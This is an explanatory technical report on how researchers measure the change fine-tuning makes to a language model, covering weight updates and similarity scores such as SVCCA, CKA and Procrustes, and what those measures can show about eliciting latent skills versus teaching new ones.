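# Measuring How Much Fine-Tuning Changes a Network, and What That Says About New Learning

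## The question and the two inferences drawn from measured change

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network, usually short and on narrow data, after a much longer first round of training on general material (pretraining). The network before fine-tuning is the base model, which may itself have been fine-tuned earlier, for instance to follow instructions. The network afterward is the fine-tuned model. The two usually have the same architecture, so researchers can measure how much fine-tuning changed the network. Many papers then treat the amount of change as a clue to whether fine-tuning taught the network something new or brought out something already there.

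In a typical study, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, on five kinds of arithmetic problem, including addition and subtraction, number sequences and least common multiples. The base model did badly. They fine-tuned it on 80% of the problems, holding back the other 20%, and accuracy rose. They then identified the components that carry out the computation on these problems before and after fine-tuning. The components were mostly the same, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate of the components.

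Fine-tuning may have taught Pythia arithmetic. Its pretraining text surely contained some sums, though, so fine-tuning may only have got it to use what it had already picked up. Accuracy would rise in both cases, so people look inside the network to tell which happened.

### Elicitation and new learning

*Elicitation* is training that makes a model use knowledge or skill it already had. For example, a base model trained on a great deal of French and English may well respond to a French sentence with another French sentence, because it was trained to continue text. After fine-tuning on a few hundred French sentences with English translations, it translates. A few hundred pairs are far too few to teach two languages, so the model must have had most of the skill already.

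*New learning* is training that gives a model knowledge or skill it did not have. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to handle insurance claims according to a flowchart with 55 nodes and 2,381 distinct routes through it. The base model could presumably discuss insurance already, but the 2,700 practice conversations were its only source for learning which document this procedure requires and what happens when the customer doesn't have it.

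Much real fine-tuning mixes the two, and the word "had" is ambiguous even in the clear cases. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) counts a model as having a fact if it answers the question correctly, and as lacking it otherwise. This rule works well enough for sorting facts, but it would count the French translator as new learning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out this problem. A model with a latent ability and a model without it can get the same score when a tester simply asks them to perform the task.

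Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, instead draw the line at "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. They specify "practically" because a language model gives almost every string some probability above zero, so on a strict reading it can already do everything. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours within this set more frequent, and capability creation, which this report calls new learning, if it adds behaviours from outside the set.

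Their mathematics shows how dramatic elicitation can look. Reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good answers, often carries a penalty for drifting away from the base model's output probabilities. The best solution to that trade-off is

$$q^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left[\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

where $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and a model that was right one time in a thousand becomes right about 96% of the time. On a benchmark this looks like mastery out of nowhere, yet all that happened is reweighting. Where $p_0$ is zero, on the other hand, the multiplication achieves nothing.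 This is why Li and Liu say that a gain in performance does not by itself show that training created a capability. Their criterion still leaves a judgement open, since somebody has to decide how many attempts the base model gets before its ability counts as absent, and they do not claim that there is one correct way to estimate it.

Whether fine-tuning brings out a latent skill or teaches a new one matters for capability evaluation. A laboratory that tests a model for a dangerous skill and sees it fail wants to know how easily someone else could make it succeed. Donoway and colleagues note that if the skill is latent, a little data and computing power may be enough to bring it out, even for people with few resources. If the skill has to be taught, the barrier is higher and easier to predict. Weak-to-strong training depends on the same distinction. Developers train a strong model on labels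 from a weaker supervisor, hoping that the labels only prompt the model to use abilities it already has and that it becomes more accurate than its supervisor. If the strong model instead learns the task from the labels, it is likely to learn the supervisor's mistakes too.

### What there is to compare

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand or several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by large matrices, applies some further operations and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers in the matrices are the *weights*, which training adjusts and which stay fixed afterwards. The vectors that each layer computes are the *activations*, which depend on the input. We can therefore compare two sets of weights directly, but to compare activations we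 must choose a set of inputs to run through both models (the probe set).

The *update* is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method that uses fewer computing resources, freezes the base weights and trains only an update formed as the product of two thin matrices. This limits the update's rank, the number of independent directions in which it can act.

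Measures of change fall into four families. Activation similarity scores, such as SVCCA and CKA, compare the vectors that the base and fine-tuned models compute on the same inputs. Weight distance is the size of the update, usually as a fraction of the size of the base weights. Update sparsity is the share of stored weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. Model diffing looks for differences between the two models in their internal features (directions in the activations, often with a readable meaning) or circuits (groups of connected components that perform a function together). Some studies use several of these measures. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) tracks both the raw activations and the features of a 26-layer model through training on four tasks.

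### "Little changed, so the ability was already there"

This first inference is appealing because knowledge has to be stored somewhere, and a tiny change can hold little of it.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, on school-level maths word problems, and let only 13 numbers vary. The model reached 91% accuracy. Its starting accuracy is unclear, because the text gives 76% but a results table lists 88.2%, which would shrink the gain to a few points. The same table shows the average across six maths benchmarks rising from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained numbers, so the improvement is real. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, and it is hard to see how a method for solving word problems could fit into that. Morris and colleagues suggest, but only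 as "one theory", that the model already had the knowledge and that the style of its answers, perhaps their length, had to change. They also limit their findings to mathematics.

The 13 numbers trained in their experiment feed through fixed matrices into the model's weight matrices, so in principle nearly every weight in those matrices shifts a little. The change is tiny when measured by the count of trained numbers but could be large when measured by the count of altered weights, so whether fine-tuning changed the model only a little depends on the measure used.

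Among the papers that compare internal features, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, make the boldest claim. They found that a dictionary of features built from a base model describes the activations of its chat-tuned version about as well, though individual features fire on different inputs. They conclude that fine-tuning "recombines existing concepts rather than learning new ones". The claim covers fine-tuning in general, not just the chat models and refusal behaviour they examined.

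Earlier research on circuits reached similar conclusions but worded them more narrowly. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reported that the circuit a base model used to track objects in a story survived fine-tuning and kept its function, but added that one task and three models cannot show whether this is typical. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found amplified circuits and no novel mechanisms in GPT-2 on the task of working out who receives an object. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-2 was already right about 98% of the time on that task. It had hardly anything left to learn from fine-tuning, so finding no new mechanism was to be expected.

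Papers on RL tend to use softer wording. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) compared an RL-trained model's reasoning, token by token, with what its base model would have written, and found that a small set of tokens accounted for the difference. It interpreted the trained model's reasoning as "not entirely newly created". *Tina* (2025) hypothesizes that small LoRA updates adapt the format of a model's reasoning but not its knowledge.

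Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, are more careful still, though others could easily cite them for the full inference. They found that RL leaves 70% to 95% of weights effectively unchanged, and they call this fresh evidence that RL *preserves* pretrained abilities better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. That claim is about old abilities, and a model can keep all of them while gaining a new one. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that this can happen, at least in a very simple network, where fine-tuning adds a feature absent from pretraining and leaves the pretrained features intact.

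The case for elicitation also draws on how few examples fine-tuning can need. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes as dominant the view that supervised fine-tuning mainly elicits what pretraining put there, and lists as one support that about a thousand examples can be enough. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues this way about a model that reasoned well after training on 1,000 samples, and adds that post-training cannot elicit a capability that pretraining never supplied. That is true by the definition of "elicit", but it does not show that pretraining sets the ceiling on performance, because post-training might also teach new capabilities. A small number of examples is not conclusive evidence of elicitation either, since in the toy models of Donoway and colleagues a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data.

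### "Much changed, so it was learned"

Fewer researchers openly defend the second inference, but Wang and colleagues come close. They chose tasks on which the base model fails, saw large changes in the connections, and wrote that new circuits emerge after fine-tuning, deliberately contrasting their findings with those of the earlier circuit papers.

Dennis and colleagues make a related argument from the rank of the update. On a travel-booking procedure, LoRA models scored at most 2.54 out of 5 for task success, against 4.11 for full fine-tuning. Across three procedures, the updates from full fine-tuning had a mean effective rank (roughly, the number of directions that carry appreciable weight) between 761 and 1,026. The 128 strongest directions held only 43% to 51% of the update's squared size. They call this "direct evidence" that learning a procedure requires high-rank changes. But they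 measured the update that full fine-tuning happened to make, some of which may be unnecessary for the task. The poor LoRA scores are better evidence of what the task requires than the rank is.

The inference is appealing partly because unfamiliar data do change a network differently. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) trained LoRA updates with the same settings and number of steps, and found that the updates had a higher effective rank when the target answers came from the original dataset than when the model had written or rephrased them. But an answer can have unfamiliar wording without containing any new information.

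Some researchers interpret a large change as damage. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), a study of networks that link images with text, reports that standard fine-tuning eliminated about 80% of the features in the base model's dictionary. The paper treats this loss as a threat to robustness and proposes a way to limit it.

### When a measurement counts as evidence

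A small change may fit elicitation perfectly and still be no evidence for it, if new learning would have produced the same small change. The quantity that matters is a likelihood ratio. For a measured change $m$,

$$\Lambda(m) = \frac{P(m \mid \text{elicitation})}{P(m \mid \text{new learning})}$$

A measurement is evidence for elicitation only to the extent that it is more probable under elicitation than under new learning. If the ratio of the first probability to the second is above 1, the measurement favours elicitation, and more strongly the larger the ratio. If the ratio is below 1, the measurement favours new learning. If it is exactly 1, the measurement does not help distinguish the two, however precise it is. Multiplying the prior odds of elicitation against new learning by this ratio gives the odds after the measurement.

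Most of the arguments above give the fraction's numerator but not its denominator. For Galichin and colleagues, the denominator is how well a base model's dictionary would describe a model that had certainly just learned something new. For Dennis and colleagues, who argue in the other direction, it is the rank of an update that only elicits existing abilities. Mukherjee and colleagues give some reason to worry that this rank could be high. They found that RL updates in four models had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, including one model that was only trained to prefer some answers over others. The comparison is loose because plain rank, unlike effective rank, counts every direction, however faint.

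If a researcher sorts scores only into "small" and "large", then whenever a small change is more probable under elicitation than under new learning, a large change must be less probable under elicitation. Either both inferences point in the right direction or neither does, but their strength can differ greatly. Suppose new learning almost never leaves a small change, while elicitation often leaves a large one. A small change would then be strong evidence for elicitation, but a large change would be very weak evidence for new learning.

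Both probabilities also depend on the training method. Morris and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL did to reach the same performance on the same maths problems. Comparing the update sizes of a supervised run and an RL run would therefore measure the effect of the training method, which could easily be mistaken for a difference between learning and elicitation. The two probabilities have to be estimated from runs that use the same method and settings, where it is known beforehand whether the model had the ability.

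## How SVCCA and CKA compare activations

Researchers run both models on a probe set of $n$ inputs and record one layer's activations in each. With a language model, they also have to choose which tokens' activations to use. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) kept only the last token of each text, so 200 texts gave 200 vectors. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) kept every token of 3,000 sentences, which gave 75,804 vectors.

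The base model's vectors form the rows of a matrix $X$, with one column for each of the layer's $p$ dimensions. The fine-tuned model's vectors form the rows of $Y$. Researchers usually then subtract each column's mean, so the scores below don't change if fine-tuning only adds the same vector to every activation. Each score reduces $X$ and $Y$ to a single number, and the scores can differ widely for the same pair of models.

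### Canonical correlation and SVCCA

Pick any weighting $w$ of the layer's dimensions, and $Xw$ is a list with one number per input. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighting of the base model's dimensions and a weighting of the fine-tuned model's dimensions whose two lists correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for the next best pair, under the condition that the new lists are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and carries on until it runs out of dimensions:

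$$\rho_i = \max_{w_X^i,\,w_Y^i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_X^i,\ Yw_Y^i)\quad\text{with}\quad Xw_X^i\perp Xw_X^j,\ \ Yw_Y^i\perp Yw_Y^j\ \text{ for } j<i$$

The simplest score is the mean of the $\rho_i$. If $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are orthonormal bases for the column spaces of $X$ and $Y$, the correlations are the singular values of $Q_Y^\top Q_X$, so computing them in practice requires no search.

Because CCA can weight the dimensions in any way, multiplying $X$ or $Y$ by any invertible matrix leaves the score unchanged, even if the matrix stretches one dimension a thousandfold. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, wanted this property so that they could compare networks with different architectures, whose neurons have no natural one-to-one match. Another reason for it is that multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$ doesn't change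 what the network computes, because the two cancel.

But CCA's invariance to invertible linear transformations makes it useless when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Some weighting of the dimensions will then generally reproduce any pattern across the inputs, so CCA finds perfect correlation even between models that have nothing in common. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score with this invariance gives the same value for all full-rank activations in that situation. A few hundred inputs are therefore too few for a layer with 4,096 dimensions. They also object that CCA ignores the stretching of dimensions, which affects training because gradient descent learns first along the directions with the most variance.

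Plain CCA has another weakness, which is that a direction with almost no variance counts as much as the main one. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) tries to fix this by throwing the small directions away. It splits each matrix into its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. It runs CCA on what is left and averages the correlations:

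$$\text{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i$$

where $k$ is the number of kept directions, or the smaller number if the two models differ. Raghu and colleagues justified the cut on the ground that many low-variance directions are mostly noise. In a small image classifier, they could reduce a layer of 512 neurons to 25 well-chosen directions and lose hardly any accuracy.

However, low-variance directions can still be important. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, found no direct correspondence in image networks between the size of a principal component and the information it holds. Dropping low-variance directions also changes what the score is invariant to. Rotating the activations or scaling them all by the same factor still doesn't affect the score, but stretching a single dimension now can, by moving it across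 the threshold.

Morcos (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, introduced a gentler fix. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction and gives more weight to those that account for more of the activations:

$$\text{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|$$

Here $h_i$ is the list $Xw_X^i$, scaled to unit length, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. The weights come from only one model, so swapping the two models can change the result. Rotating $X$ can also change it, because each weight is a sum of absolute values over individual columns. Kornblith and colleagues showed that if you square those inner products and the correlations, the formula becomes the $R^2$ of an ordinary linear regression that predicts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's.

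### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the inputs instead of the dimensions. The matrix $K=XX^\top$ is an $n\times n$ table in which each entry is the dot product of the base model's vectors for two inputs, a measure of how alike the model represents them. $L=YY^\top$ is the same table for the fine-tuned model. If both models place two questions about tax close together and a question about football far away, the tables agree on those entries. CKA measures the agreement over the whole table:

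$$\text{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}},\qquad \text{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

HSIC is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a general measure of dependence between two sets of variables. The matrix $H=I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ subtracts the means. Once the columns of $X$ and $Y$ have mean zero, the formula reduces to

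$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

This is linear CKA. Other versions replace the dot product with another measure of how alike two inputs are, but Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with them in most experiments, and almost everyone has used linear CKA since.

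Rotating, reflecting or reordering the dimensions leaves CKA unchanged, because dot products between inputs stay the same, and so does multiplying all activations by one factor. Stretching a single dimension does change it. To see how much each direction counts, write $\lambda_X^i$ for the variance along the $i$-th principal component (up to a constant factor) and $u_X^i$ for the pattern it makes across the inputs:

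$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

CKA sums the matches between pairs of directions, weighting each match by the product of the two directions' variances (the $\lambda$'s). Averaging the squared CCA correlations gives the same sum without these weights.

Much of CKA's popularity comes from one test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image network from different random starting weights, then tried to find each layer's counterpart in another copy by picking the layer with the highest similarity. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 15.1% for SVCCA and 11.1% for PWCCA. This gap disappeared on Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, where all the scores did reasonably well. At one of the four places in the layer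 where the activations could be read out, mean CCA was right 90.9% of the time and linear CKA 73.6%. Matching layers across separately trained networks is also a different task from detecting what fine-tuning changed.

### Orthogonal Procrustes

An older method answers a more geometric question: how far apart are the two clouds of points after the best possible rotation? The orthogonal Procrustes distance is

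$$d(X,Y)=\min_{R^\top R=I}\|Y-XR\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Researchers usually scale both matrices to $\|X\|_F=\|Y\|_F=1$ first, which puts the distance between 0 and 2. Like CKA, it then stays the same under rotation, reflection, reordering and uniform scaling. The difference lies in the weighting, because Procrustes does not square the variances and so gives the largest directions less of a head start.

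### When the two models share coordinates

All these invariances make sense for networks trained separately. Neuron 7 in one network doesn't correspond to neuron 7 in the other, so a score that depended on the order of the neurons would be meaningless.

A fine-tuned model, by contrast, starts as an exact copy of its base. At least at first, each neuron keeps its role, and the weights in later layers depend on it. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the activations at layer 10 by 90 degrees but leaves layer 11 unchanged. Layer 11 now gets scrambled input and the model may produce nonsense, yet CKA and SVCCA are both exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. If fine-tuning also rotates layer 11's weights to match, the scores are the same, but now they correctly reflect that the model computes what it did before. The activations of layer 10 alone can't distinguish these cases.

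*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, gives the general rule that a score should be invariant to exactly those transformations that leave the two representations equivalent for the purpose at hand. Its example is word vectors in which each axis has a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". Rotating the vectors would destroy that meaning, so a score that is invariant to rotation is unsuitable.

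When $X$ and $Y$ share coordinates, a cruder option is to compute $\|Y-X\|_F/\|X\|_F$ without any fitting. Comparing this with the Procrustes distance, using the same scaling for both, would show how much of the change a rotation can account for.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that the choice of measure may not matter much. They prove that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task, and their activations match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers, then the individual units that the task relies on must also match, up to rescaling. But the guaranteed share of matching units is the number the task needs divided by the width of the layer, so a task that needs 100 units in a layer of 4,000 guarantees a match for only 2.5% of them. The guarantee is strong only when a network has no spare capacity, which isn't the case for a large language model fine-tuned on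 something narrow.

### A new feature that barely moves the score

The weighting by variance matters more for the question of new learning than any of the invariances do. A very small example shows why.

For example, a layer in the base model might have two dimensions, one holding a feature $a$ with standard deviation 10 and the other a feature $b$ with standard deviation 1. Both features have mean zero, and they are uncorrelated. Fine-tuning leaves $a$ unchanged and replaces $b$ with a feature $c$ that the base model did not represent in this layer. The new feature also has standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $a$ and $b$. Fine-tuning has therefore replaced half of the layer's features.

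For linear CKA we need three small matrices. Leaving out a factor of $n$ that cancels,

$$X^\top X=Y^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The numerator is $100^2=10{,}000$. The denominator is $\sqrt{10{,}001}\times\sqrt{10{,}001}=10{,}001$. CKA is therefore $10{,}000/10{,}001$, or 0.9999.

SVCCA does even worse. Feature $a$ accounts for 100/101 of the variance, about 99.01%, so a 99% threshold keeps $a$ and discards everything else. The one remaining correlation is perfect, which gives a score of 1. A 99.5% threshold would have kept both directions and given 0.5, so the score depends on a threshold that people mostly set by habit.

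| Score | Leaves the score unchanged | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | any invertible linear map | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99% cut | rotation, uniform scaling | 1 |
| PWCCA | uniform scaling | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, uniform scaling | 10,000/10,001 ≈ 0.9999 |
| Procrustes distance (0 = identical, 2 = maximum) | rotation, uniform scaling | 2/101 ≈ 0.02 |

Mean CCA's score of 0.5 is right in this case, since one of the two features survived. But the score would be the same if $b$ had been meaningless noise, which is why people moved away from mean CCA.

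More generally, if the replaced feature is $s$ times as large as the main one, linear CKA is $1/(1+s^4)$, so replacing a feature half the size of the main one still leaves a score of 0.94. The fourth power appears because CKA multiplies variances, which are already squares.

A small feature can still determine the model's answer, because later layers can multiply it by a large weight. Suppose fine-tuning taught a model to track whether a customer has supplied a certain document, and the model stored this as a small feature along one direction. CKA on that layer could easily stay above 0.999. A score this high would then be about as probable under new learning as under elicitation, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and the score would provide very little evidence for either.

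### Too few inputs push CKA towards 1

Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated sets of random vectors, each with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions. Linear CKA between them was 0.976.

This happens because random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. Almost every dot product between two different inputs is therefore close to zero compared with the dot product of an input with itself. The tables $K$ and $L$ look alike only because both have large numbers on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and almost nothing elsewhere.

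Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for the score of two unrelated random matrices. When both have $p$ dimensions it simplifies to

$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{p}{p+n+1}$$

The formula gives 0.976 for 8,192 and 200, which matches what Tang and colleagues measured. More inputs help, but slowly; with 10,000, the formula still gives 0.45.

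The remedy is to leave the diagonals out. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the two tables with zeros on the diagonal. The corrected estimator is

$$\text{HSIC}_u(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1\;\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

The first term compares the tables over pairs of *different* inputs, and the other two replace the step of subtracting the means. Using $\text{HSIC}_u$ for all three HSIC terms in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which can range from −1 to 1. It was 0.001 on Tang and colleagues' random vectors.

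Real activations are less extreme than random ones, because a few directions usually carry most of the variance. Among 14 language models, again with 200 inputs, the correction lowered the average score of unrelated pairs from 0.718 to 0.646. The number of inputs needed depends on the models and the version of CKA. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), a study of image models, found that most versions gave stable scores by 10,000 images, while a version that focuses on close neighbours needed 30,000.

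Murphy and colleagues, who compare image networks with brain recordings, show how the bias can mislead people. They shuffled the brain data, so that the response to a picture of a dog might be paired with the network's activations for a picture of a chair. Uncorrected CKA barely fell for one type of recording and did not fall at all for the other, while debiased CKA correctly fell to zero.

The correction is not hard to apply. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* used zeroed diagonals in 2020, in a method that computes CKA batch by batch to save memory.

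Uncorrected CKA is still used, though. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting in fine-tuned models, defines CKA by the original formula, without the zeroed diagonals of *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*. In a comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version on a few hundred inputs, the bias pushes the score towards 1, and people read a higher score as less change.

Even after debiasing corrects the arithmetic, unrelated models can get high CKA scores. Tang and colleagues compared seven language models from different families, none derived from another, and got debiased scores between 0.61 and 0.80. When they replaced all the weights with random numbers, most pairs fell to between 0.31 and 0.54, so training accounts for much of the similarity. Models that learn from similar text apparently end up with similar geometry. Some unrelated pairs scored higher than a model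 and its instruction-tuned version. A debiased CKA of 0.7 therefore doesn't show that two models have much in common beyond being trained language models.

### Moving CKA without changing what the network does

So far the trouble has been scores that are too high. CKA can also fall a long way when nothing important has happened. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out exactly how. Take a set of activations $X$ and make a copy. In the copy, leave a fraction $\rho\le\frac12$ of the points where they are (call them $S$) and slide all the others a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows without limit, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

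$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\mathbb E_{x\in S}[x]\|^2}{\mathbb E_{x\in X}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\dim_{PR}(X)},\qquad \dim_{PR}(X)=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The last factor is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the activations effectively use.

The most striking case is a single outlier. Because CKA subtracts the means, shifting every point but one is equivalent to moving that one point in the opposite direction. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, the outlier started at a typical distance from the centre, and the participation ratio is 100. The limit of CKA is then about $\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times1\times10$, or 0.001. CKA is practically zero even though the other 9,999 points have kept exactly the same positions relative to one another.

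Moving a whole class of points can be just as harmless. If a flat boundary separates two classes, one of them can slide any distance parallel to the boundary, and the same classifier will still separate them with the same margins, even though CKA drops. The next layer's output stays the same if its weights are at right angles to the direction of movement.

Davari and colleagues also optimised networks directly for a chosen CKA value, and could push the score high or low without substantially changing how the networks behaved. Fine-tuning doesn't try to manipulate CKA, but outliers also occur naturally. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced a well-known pattern of high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant data points. It therefore makes sense to check whether a handful of inputs accounts for the score between an ordinary pair of models before interpreting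 it.

### Which scores track behaviour

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed choosing between scores by experiment. A good score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and to no others. They tested linear CKA, Procrustes and three versions of CCA, including PWCCA but not SVCCA.

They began with BERT, an early language model from Google, and deleted principal components from its last layer, smallest first. To see what this destroyed, they trained a linear classifier (a probe) to read a sentence's sentiment from the remaining activations. Their yardstick for a noticeable change was the distance between two BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights.

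CKA did not pass that threshold until 97% of the components had been removed. By then the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing would get 50%. Procrustes passed it with about 85% of components removed and accuracy at about 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% removed and accuracy at about 75%. The effect in the two-feature example therefore also occurs in a real language model.

PWCCA failed in the opposite way. It measured a greater distance between layer 7 of two BERT models with different starting weights than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. Starting weights affected the distance more than depth did, even though they barely change what a probe can decode and depth changes it a lot.

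For a more systematic test, Ding and colleagues collected sets of models or layers and used the most accurate one in each set as a reference. They then checked whether those that behaved most differently from the reference also had the largest measured distance from it. The table gives the rank correlations for the language models, where 1 would mean that ranking by distance and ranking by difference in behaviour produce the same order.

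| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
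| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes is the most consistent, never far from the best score in its row. The row most relevant to this report is the one where only the fine-tuning seed varied. In that test, 100 copies of the same BERT model were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. All three measures detected some of that difference, CKA the least, even though Ding and colleagues computed them only on ordinary sentences.

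In the last two rows, no score tracked differences in behaviour well, either when both pretraining and fine-tuning varied or when image networks were tested on corrupted pictures. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be because the models differed less in accuracy there. Even a perfect correlation in this table would show only that distance tracks *how much* behaviour differs, not whether a difference came from a new ability or from one the base model already had.

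Model stitching is another way to test a similarity score. Researchers take one network's activations at some layer, pass them through a simple linear map, and feed them into the upper half of a second network. If the combination still works, the second network can use what the first one computes. Csiszárik and colleagues did this with image networks and found that similarity scores poorly predicted how well the stitched networks performed. Some combinations worked very well and still differed in CKA. They also cite a study by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which CKA stayed constant as networks learned new tasks, even though accuracy on the old tasks collapsed.

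Stitching can miss differences too. Smith and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can succeed between networks that solve the same task from different visual cues. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, offer a stricter version. For each training image, they adjust random noise until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents the real image. They fit the linear map on these synthetic images, using the second network's responses to them as the target, and then test the stitched network on normal images. If the two networks rely on different cues, the second responds differently to the synthetic images than to the real ones, so the fitted map is wrong. This method exposed differences that ordinary stitching had missed, though only in image classifiers.

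Stitching could be even simpler for a base model and its fine-tuned version. Because the two share coordinates, one could feed the fine-tuned model's activations directly into the base model's upper layers without a map. This would detect the uncompensated rotation at layer 10, which CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes all miss.

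## What activation similarity shows between base and fine-tuned models

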